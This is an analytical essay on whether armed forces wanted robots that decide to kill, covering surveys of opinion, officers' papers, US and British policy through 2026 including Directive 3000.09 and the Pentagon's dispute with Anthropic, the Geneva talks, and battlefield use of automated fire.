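Moshkina and Arkin admitted that their sample did not represent the groups they were interested in, and they ran statistical tests only on the roboticists' answers. They advertised the survey through magazines, online discussion groups and Arkin's own talks, and gave handouts to trainee Army officers at Georgia Tech. They emailed some legislators directly, but everyone else had to ask for a link. The typical respondent was an American or western European man in his twenties or thirties, and 86 per cent of all respondents had a positive attitude to robots.

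Some people probably quit the survey because they disliked the subject. Eighty-seven people started it but did not complete enough to be counted, and 43 per cent of them stopped when they reached the questions on roles and killing. Moshkina and Arkin attributed this to discomfort with lethal robots. If they were right, the remaining answers overstate acceptance of such robots.

The groups also overlapped heavily. Of the 234 roboticists, 27 per cent, or about 63 people, had military experience, so about half of the people in the "military experience" column had also done research on robots. People in that column did not have to be serving or American, and 45 per cent of all respondents had grown up outside the United States.

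The policymakers' answers are even harder to interpret. Emails to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon brought 13 replies, so most of the 69 policymakers must have come from elsewhere. State legislators don't buy weapons for the Pentagon in any case. About half of the 69 had also done robotics research.

The questions would have been a problem even with a perfect sample. Moshkina and Arkin asked about killing within the laws of war, which left out the main objection to such robots, that they could not tell a civilian from a fighter. A lawyer who thought no robot would ever be able to do this could still agree that a robot would be acceptable if it could.

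The survey measured what some people would accept, which is different from what they wanted. Their answers are not enough even to predict what an armed force would do.

### What officers wrote for one another

Officers' professional papers are better evidence of what they wanted than surveys are, because officers could explain their reasons. The papers are no more representative, since officers who write about robots tend to have strong views on them, and student papers at the Naval War College include a notice that the views are personal.

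The most enthusiastic paper was *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Guetlein, 2005), by an Air Force major. Guetlein called the human "the weakest link in the kill chain" of the future. He was sure that weapons that could manage without one would eventually be used, and he wanted the United States to start exploiting them. He thought they would be cheaper, need less radio capacity and cut the time for an attack from hours to seconds. Commanders would set how likely it had to be that a target was genuine before the weapon attacked. A drone hunting tanks over a city would need a high probability that it had found one, but commanders could lower the threshold over an empty desert.

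Yet Guetlein wrote because the armed forces were not doing what he wanted. He complained of "a reluctance to arm them" and of a strong military culture of keeping a person in the loop, which Watts also described as an obstacle two years later. Like Canning, he reported a restriction that he wanted to change, quoting a statement that Air Force doctrine "currently does not allow for autonomous delivery" of weapons. Doctrine is official guidance on how to fight, and a service can rewrite it, so this was less than a ban.

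In *Unmanned Systems: A Genuine Revolution in Military Affairs?*, published in the Royal Air Force's journal, the British officer Major S. G. Heath expected unmanned combat aircraft to be in service by 2030 but doubted that commanders would let them fire without human authority. A commander would have to trust the machine where fighters and civilians looked alike and where the enemy was trying to deceive it. In the Kosovo war of 1999, drones found many targets, but crews of manned aircraft had to confirm every one. Heath also quoted DARPA as saying of the combat drone it was developing that "lethal operations will require human authorisation". DARPA had reason to advertise what its aircraft could do, so its statement is good evidence of the rule at the time.

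Major Daniel Davis, an Army cavalry officer, thought that letting robots fire without a human decision was wrong as well as premature. In *Who decides* (Armed Forces Journal, 2007), he argued that soldiers can show mercy, that enemies who expect mercy are more willing to surrender, and that enemies who faced merciless machines would fight to the death. He quoted at length Colonel Fetterman of Future Combat Systems, who opposed letting machines decide to kill but was happy for robots to find a target, carry the weapon to it and check the damage. Davis worked in the office that Fetterman managed, so their opinions are not independent.

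Fetterman supported his view with a story from Iraq. His men had just shot two gunmen outside a walled courtyard and were about to storm it. He heard women and children wailing inside, felt sure no fighters were left, and told the squad to wait while he went in with an interpreter. He found a woman, a toddler and a baby. A robot following a fixed drill might well have killed them, but so might the squad, whose leader was about to follow the drill he had learned. The story is a good argument for having someone who can interrupt an attack, but a weaker argument that human soldiers will hold back by themselves.

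Davis conceded that some people in the American defence community wanted to shift from soldiers towards robots. Another Army major, David Bigelow, seemed more open to this in the same month. Bigelow, who was studying under an arrangement with the arms maker Lockheed Martin, wrote in *Fast forward to the robot dilemma* (Armed Forces Journal, 2007) that it would be unethical to build a fully autonomous military robot without "a sound moral framework". By "fully autonomous" he meant a machine that could depart from its own programming, so his condition was less strict than it sounds.

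Bigelow regarded a robot that fires within limits set before the mission as an advanced tool, for which its human user is responsible. In his imagined battle in Mogadishu in 2025, a robot in "defend only" mode shoots at attackers and kills a civilian who has deliberately jumped into its line of fire, and investigators clear the commander. Most people would call this robot an autonomous weapon because no person chose that shot, and Bigelow did not object to it in principle.

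In *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?*, a Naval War College paper, Navy lieutenant commander Hilliker (2010) proposed using autonomous lethal robots when saving your own troops matters more than avoiding the political damage from civilian deaths. He thought this rule would favour the robots in a total war, but would favour a human in the loop in a counterinsurgency, because the enemy would broadcast every mistake. The United States was fighting two counterinsurgencies at the time, so his rule meant keeping a human in the loop for the time being.

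Hilliker's evidence was weaker than his reasoning. He wrongly blamed automation for the South African gun accident and the misidentification of the Iranian airliner. He also cited Arkin's survey to show that the public would not accept robots that fire without a human decision, although the way Arkin recruited respondents made the survey weak evidence of public opinion.

These officers disagreed much more about the future than about the present. None described a service that was already asking for robots that would choose human targets. Guetlein, who most wanted the services to change, gave the clearest account of their reluctance.

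### Later surveys asked different questions

In May 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, had the polling company YouGov ask Americans how they felt about letting machines make lethal targeting decisions. The question began by explaining that human controllers piloted the drones then in use (Carpenter, *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, 2013). Some respondents read about "killer robots" and others about "fully autonomous weapons", but the wording made no significant difference. Of 1,000 respondents, 55 per cent were opposed and 26 per cent in favour, Carpenter reported in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva.

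People closer to the military were more opposed, the reverse of what Moshkina and Arkin had found. Carpenter wrote in a later Duck of Minerva post, *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), that a majority of military personnel opposed the weapons. Supporters mostly hoped to save American lives, but Carpenter noted that active-duty respondents did not share this thinking.

This result counts against the view that soldiers wanted such weapons, but it rests on very few soldiers. Active-duty troops made up roughly 0.6 per cent of American adults, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include about six of them. It would also include perhaps 90 veterans, a better basis for comparison but still a small one.

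Answers to such questions can also change with how the weapons are described. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, criticised Carpenter's wording as leading and emotive, and cited a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz in which opposition fell from 48 to 27 per cent when people read that the weapons would protect American soldiers and work better than remote-controlled ones. Carpenter's test of the two names answers the complaint about the words "killer robots", but it doesn't show what people would have said if she had told them about such benefits.

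Galliott and Wyatt did reach a large number of people in uniform. In early 2019 they surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, almost all aged 18 to 24. They asked how willing the cadets would be to deploy on a combat mission in a team with robots, and described four levels of independence:

1. A human operator controls every function. Only 3.3 per cent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling.
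2. The robot performs some preprogrammed functions by itself under human control. About 6 per cent were unwilling to some degree.
3. The robot makes preprogrammed decisions about using force within a set area. A slim majority, 51.7 per cent, were still willing or somewhat willing.
4. The robot decides on force independently, as a lethal autonomous weapon would.

In Galliott and Wyatt's survey, 41.9 per cent of Navy cadets, 48.2 per cent of Army cadets and 50 per cent of Air Force cadets were unwilling to some degree to deploy with the fully autonomous robot. Weighted by group size, this comes to about 47 per cent, with the rest either willing or unsure. The cadets were clearly wary, but these figures don't support Galliott and Wyatt's statement that "a significant majority" would refuse.

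More surprisingly, half of the cadets would have gone to war beside the preprogrammed robot, which has much in common with blanket approval.

Willingness to deploy beside a robot depends partly on concern for personal safety. A cadet might refuse to patrol with a machine that could shoot him by mistake, but accept the Navy sending it into an empty stretch of sea. The cadets' worries fit this reading. Over 86 per cent rated targeting accuracy as an important risk, followed by safety at 83 per cent, loss of human control at 75.5 per cent and accountability at 59 per cent.

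The most recent survey covered civilians in far more countries. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. It asked how much they supported six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each set, the AI advised people in one use, acted with a human in the loop in another and acted autonomously in the third. Support was lower for the lethal uses and fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

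Support for military uses of AI was higher among people who thought AI was useful in general and people with hawkish views on foreign policy. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions affected support mainly for the fully autonomous lethal use. Jungherr and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that people who saw AI as risky were also more supportive, perhaps because they feared facing an enemy that had it.

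| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer on a machine that decides to kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshkina and Arkin, 2007 | 127 volunteers with military experience | Is it acceptable for it to take life within the laws of war? | 44 per cent agreed, on average |
| Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 American adults | How do you feel about giving machines lethal targeting decisions? | 55 per cent opposed |
| Galliott and Wyatt, 2019 | Over 800 Australian officer cadets | Would you deploy in a team with it? | About 47 per cent unwilling |
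| Jungherr and colleagues, 2026 | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Do you support this military use of AI? | Least supported of six uses in every country |

The percentages do not form a trend, because each comes from asking different people a different question. The 2007 and 2013 surveys give opposite results on whether military people like autonomous weapons more or less than civilians do. Neither result is strong enough to outweigh the other, because Moshkina and Arkin's military group included many roboticists and was told that the robot would obey the law, while Carpenter's included very few serving troops.

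In the surveys of 2007, 2019 and 2026, people were less comfortable when a machine took over more of the decision to use force. This held for volunteers who liked robots, for cadets and for the public in countries as different as China and Finland, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

An armed force could buy an autonomous weapon that most of its members disliked, but it would then have to get them to use it. Galliott and Wyatt pointed out that if a platoon commander does not trust a robot, the soldiers are unlikely to trust it either and will probably leave it behind, regardless of doctrine.

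## What did armed forces do when they had to decide?

Most of the people who argued about armed robots in the late 2000s did not have to make decisions about them, but later governments had to write policies, approve budgets and choose what to send to war. Their choices are a good test of forecasts such as Singer's, that robots would gain more and more freedom to fire, and Cohen's, that people would always want humans in the loop. They are a poorer test of what armed forces wanted in 2009, because a government that bought an autonomous weapon in 2026 may have wanted one all along or may have been reacting to an unforeseen war.

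### Britain's answer in 2011

In March 2011, the British Ministry of Defence said in a doctrine note, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, that it did not intend to develop systems that operated without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons. It did want more automation where that would make its aircraft more effective. Two years earlier, the US Air Force had only asked political and military leaders to settle the question.

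The ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for a machine that understands a commander's wider intent and works out for itself how to achieve it, with something like a human's grasp of the situation. No machine in 2011 came close to meeting this definition, under which the radar-hunting Harpy is merely automated. Britain could therefore have promised never to build an autonomous weapon and still bought something like the Harpy. The ministry's separate statement about human intervention only partly closed this gap, since launching a weapon is also a human intervention. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that Britain's definition differed from those of most other governments.

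The note also expressed concern that technology was advancing faster than policy, and that war might become more likely if machines kept its horrors at a distance. The ministry would hardly have drawn attention to these dangers if it had been quietly planning for robots that choose their own targets. Little had changed since 2009 that could explain the British position, so the ministry probably already held it then.

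### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The United States followed in November 2012 with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09. In it, the deputy defense secretary, Ashton Carter, ordered designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive bound the whole department, unlike the roadmaps and the Air Force's Flight Plan.

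Some of what this requires is quite concrete:

- The military must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the weapon is doing, and switch its functions on and off.
- Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

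Carter left open how much judgment is appropriate, who has to exercise it, and when. The wording could cover a pilot who watches two men beside a road for twenty minutes before firing. It could also cover a commander who sends out a drone in the morning to attack any tank it finds in an empty valley before dark, since both have exercised judgment over the use of force. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop.

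There is a reasonable case for a standard as vague as "appropriate", because it can vary with the weapon and the place. If Carter had required a person to approve every target, he would have outlawed the automatic mode of Phalanx, while requiring only general supervision would have allowed a robot to operate in a village with little oversight. But the officials who decide what is appropriate work for the department that wants the weapon.

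The directive looks much more like a product of the late 2000s than a response to new events. The Air Force had asked for a decision, and Carter's stated aim was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which fairly describes the Patriot shootdowns. But in the summer of 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions".

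### How a weapon gets approved

The Pentagon kept the phrase about human judgment when it reissued the directive as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under this version, approval works as follows:

1. The service that wants the weapon works out whether it is autonomous. If an operator selects each target or specific group of targets, the weapon is "semi-autonomous" and needs no senior review.
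2. An autonomous weapon may be exempt. The exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or unmanned vehicles against attacking equipment. They also cover non-lethal means such as jamming, if the target is equipment.
3. If no exemption applies, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target.
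4. Three senior officials must approve it again before fielding, after realistic tests and a legal review.
5. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a particular model of tank does not. A commander therefore cannot make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous by approving a type of target in advance. Singer's imagined robot that fires at any T-80 in its zone would need both approvals.

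The table applies the 2023 rules to weapons of the kinds discussed earlier, as if the United States wanted to buy them now.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on a crewed ship | No | It defends the crew against missiles, under their supervision |
| Deep-water mine such as CAPTOR | No | The directive does not cover mines |
| Harpy, sent to search an area for radars | Yes | No operator selects the radar |
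| Border gun with an automatic mode | Yes | It would select people, and the exemption for defences covers only equipment |
| Drone that picks new targets after losing contact | Yes | It has an autonomous mode |
| Robot that hunts insurgents | Yes | No operator selects the person |

If the answer is "yes", officials must review the weapon, but they can still approve it. The directive does not rule out even the robot that hunts insurgents.

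The American services had a procedure for asking permission for autonomous weapons, but for seven years there was no public sign that any of them had used it. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. This is some of the best evidence against the view that the services were eager for such weapons.

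But the evidence has gaps. A Pentagon spokesperson told reporters for DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that the department does not discuss individual cases, so a secret approval is possible. Having to persuade three senior officials twice may also have deterred people who did want such weapons. And early research needs no approval, as Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy, stressed to Breaking Defense (2023). Breaking Defense noted that even the most advanced projects, such as the Air Force's drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, were still experiments. A service could therefore spend years and a great deal of money on an autonomous weapon before it needed approval.

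### What the 2023 revision changed

*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that officials presented the revision as a clarification. An article for the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, found the new version "remarkably similar" to the old one at first reading. Two of the changes are less alarming than they look.

The 2012 directive required that an unmanned vehicle with a semi-autonomous weapon be unable, if it lost radio contact, to attack targets that no operator had selected. The 2023 text omits this rule, but a drone built to choose new targets when an enemy jams it still needs senior approval, as it did in 2012, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons now applies only to those with no autonomous mode. The omission therefore does not show that the Pentagon had accepted Singer's first exception, the robot that fires when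 it cannot reach its operator.

The 2023 text also leaves out Carter's statement that the waiver for urgent need could not be used to skip the legal review. However, the waiver covers only the senior review, and a separate paragraph still requires each service to review the legality of its weapons.

A third, more important change widened the exemption for defensive weapons. In 2012 it covered bases with people in them and vehicles with people on board. The Pentagon has since added supervised weapons that defend drones or unmanned ships. Phalanx fires by itself to save a crew, but on an unmanned ship automatic fire protects only money and equipment. Singer expected exceptions to extend beyond their original reasons in this way, and this is the clearest example in American policy. The change is limited, because a person must still supervise the weapon and it may not select people as targets.

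The Pentagon probably had no such exemption in mind in 2009, when it had few unmanned vessels worth defending. By 2023 the Navy was experimenting with large ones.

### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who signed the revised directive in January 2023, announced a programme called Replicator that August. The Pentagon planned to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles within two years. Hicks wanted platforms that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". The purpose was to keep pace with China, according to *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak's (2023) report for the Associated Press.

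Hicks committed the Pentagon to fielding the vehicles, which is far stronger evidence than a forecast. But a drone that flew itself to an area and then waited for permission to attack would have met her goal. Bajak found little dispute among scientists, companies and officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Much as in 2009, officials insisted that humans would always be in control, while outside experts expected faster data processing and swarms of drones to reduce people to supervisors.

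Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, said at the time, "There's no AI running around on its own." Most of the Pentagon's 800 or so unclassified AI projects helped people interpret information.

Like Replicator, LOCAAS was meant to provide large numbers of cheap weapons, but the Pentagon let the program lapse when its wars were against insurgents rather than enemies with mobile launchers. China had many more such launchers. Replicator therefore looks like an old idea that a new rival made attractive, so it is weak evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a fleet in 2009.

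### The order of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told them to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which it must then review every year.

Trump did not specify what should change in the directive. He required AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defined controllable as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop can do that. The order neither requires a person to approve each attack nor directs the Pentagon to stop asking for approval.

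He cited foreign competition, writing that rivals were using sophisticated autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". That concern is hard to trace back to 2009, when the Pentagon's plans for ground robots and drones mainly addressed insurgents, roadside bombs and a shortage of pilots.

A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, objected in a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick an autonomous weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases to American forces, a danger that writers in the late 2000s mostly missed. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied that risk.

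The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No new version of the directive seems to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy. In July, Tan (2026) described continuing disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. CSIS wanted a broader definition, and its *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which assigns targets to many drones should itself count as a weapon, because that is where the machine would make the lethal decision. This is a good point, since if one program picks 50 targets and sends a simple drone to each, none of the drones has selected a target.

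Written policy also only partly shows what armed forces do in practice. In October the congressional watchdog reported that the Pentagon did not always closely follow its own guidelines in its AI projects, including weapons (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it examined included software for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

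### The Senate committee's rules

Congress was drafting rules of its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill on 10 June, five days after Trump's order. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee wanted to write the Pentagon's senior review into law, along with several requirements for the weapons themselves:

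- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene, and end an attack.
- A fail-safe must let people take manual control.
- The weapon must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

The committee would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Air Force had left that question to a headquarters office in 2009.

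All of these rules would allow a weapon that fires first and lets a person stop it afterwards. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The text came largely from two senior Democrats, and the Republican majority accepted it, so by 2026 leading members of both parties on the committee were prepared to regulate autonomous weapons rather than prohibit them. The committee's vote did not make the text law, and the Pentagon office that would have to check the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

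### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon decided to require companies that sell it AI to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association called "unprecedented coercive actions".

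Trump's June order extended the principle to all suppliers. It bars companies from keeping the ability to block or disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate this policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

The Pentagon may have been about to put Anthropic's models in charge of weapons, or it may equally have objected to the principle that a supplier could veto a lawful military operation. An army with no plans to fire on a hospital would still not let its shell supplier forbid such an attack by contract. Either way, the Pentagon was willing to fight publicly with a major supplier for the freedom to build fully autonomous weapons. The Air Force had wanted to keep the same option open in 2009, but it had not had to give up anything to do so.

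### An Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new headquarters for autonomous warfare under a four-star officer. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reported that it would be the armed forces' twelfth combatant command. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that its purpose was to fix a purchasing system that could not keep up with technology.

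A memo of 30 November set the timetable, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, published two days later:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
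| 1 October 2027 | Command begins operating |

Congress must pass a law to create a command of this kind. The officials in charge, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that if it did not, Hegseth could delegate powers he already had.

According to CSIS, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced Replicator, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon then requested roughly $54 billion for fiscal 2027. The request is about 240 times the starting amount and about twelve times what the Pentagon set aside for researching and buying drones and ground robots in fiscal 2009. The comparison with 2009 doesn't adjust for inflation or for differences in what the two figures include.

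Despite its name, the command's mission is mostly about unmanned weapons. West and Strasiser described it as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. They did not mention who decides to fire, and a drone that a soldier flies with a headset and hand controller would serve this mission well.

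### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a United Nations convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. They told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference of the convention's members in November 2026, but did not decide whether the agreement should be binding.

No treaty on autonomous weapons was in force when that conference ended, and the conference could not have brought one into force immediately, because a new protocol to the convention takes effect only six months after 20 governments have accepted it. The members also decide by consensus, so one government can block a text. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, international bodies have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

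The United States preferred voluntary promises. It drew up a pledge on the responsible military use of AI, but Bajak reported in late 2023 that China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had not signed it.

Diplomacy of this kind is poor evidence of what an armed force wants. A government may resist a ban because it intends to build the weapon, because it expects others to cheat, or because its lawyers worry that the ban would cover existing weapons such as Phalanx. The governments that resisted limits did not have to say which reason applied.

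### What has happened in battle

The clearest confirmed use of automated fire since 2010 has been in missile defence. CNN reported that in January 2024 the American destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun against a missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile of the ship. The Navy had bought Phalanx for this purpose more than 40 years earlier.

The most famous claim about a machine attacking people on its own comes from Libya. In March 2021 a panel of UN experts reported that forces on the government's side had attacked retreating troops in 2020 with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target in any particular attack, or that anyone died as a result, but news reports soon described the first killing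 by an autonomous robot.

STM, the manufacturer, had advertised the drone's autonomous abilities. After the report, the company's head said the drone attacked only if an operator pressed a button. A manufacturer has reason to boast of autonomy before a sale and deny it after a scandal, so both statements are weak evidence without records from the attack. Outsiders had the same problem with Samsung's border gun.

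Ukraine provides better evidence, because both sides use drones for about 80 per cent of their strike missions. According to CSIS, most of these drones still depend on people. A single small drone may need three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch for jamming, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software that recognises targets or helps with navigation has become routine. If a pilot picks out a truck, jamming cuts the link, and software steers the drone the rest of the way, the pilot has still made the decision to fire, as with a homing missile.

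CSIS is less clear about Russia. *Defining Autonomy* states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", with Russia's V2U drone the closest to it, but later states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both statements may be true, because end-to-end autonomy would require a machine to take a goal, plan its own route, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it. A drone that followed a route set by a person and then chose its own target would not meet that standard, but it would be an autonomous weapon as defined here. CSIS does not describe a particular attack in which a V2U chose its own target. Russian use of autonomous weapons against Ukraine is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for Phalanx.

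American forces used a great deal of AI in the 2026 war with Iran, but they used it to help people plan strikes. Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said this in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Humans formally stayed in the loop. Witnesses at a congressional hearing that September doubted this was enough, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They thought a person who approves what the software proposes may not really control it.

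### Where hindsight misleads

Adams predicted in 2001 the kind of jamming later seen in Ukraine, and the Air Force's 2009 plan also allowed for an enemy who cut the links. Officers of the time seem to have wanted autonomy only if the links failed. While the links worked, they preferred human control, and over Iraq and Afghanistan the links mostly worked well enough to fly a Predator from Nevada. In Ukraine, jamming did make links fail, so the later interest in autonomy is a poor guide to how much of it officers wanted for the wars they were fighting in the late 2000s.

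Nobody could have built a working robot that hunts people, so the long absence of such robots doesn't prove that nobody wanted them. Weapons that hunt radars or tanks are a fairer test, because engineers had already made them work. The United States had given up several of these by 2009, and there was still no sign in 2019 that it had approved a new one, which suggests reluctance.

Some of the boldest forecasts failed. Pike expected the Army to field armed robots with superhuman intellect by 2019, and autonomous armed robots to be operating by about 2020. Joint Forces Command thought autonomous robots might be the norm on the battlefield by 2025. Drones were the norm in Ukraine in 2025, but people flew nearly all of them.

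Singer gave no date, so his prediction is harder to prove wrong, but his account of the cause can be checked. He expected officers to weaken their own rule by making a series of sensible exceptions. The exemption for defending unmanned ships fits that account well, but the events of 2026 do not. That year a president ordered the faster adoption of AI and cited foreign rivals, while a Senate committee tried to write the Pentagon's internal review into law. If American forces do field robots that choose human targets, Singer will have been right about the outcome, but the cause may have had more to do with China than with the gradual loss of scruples he described.
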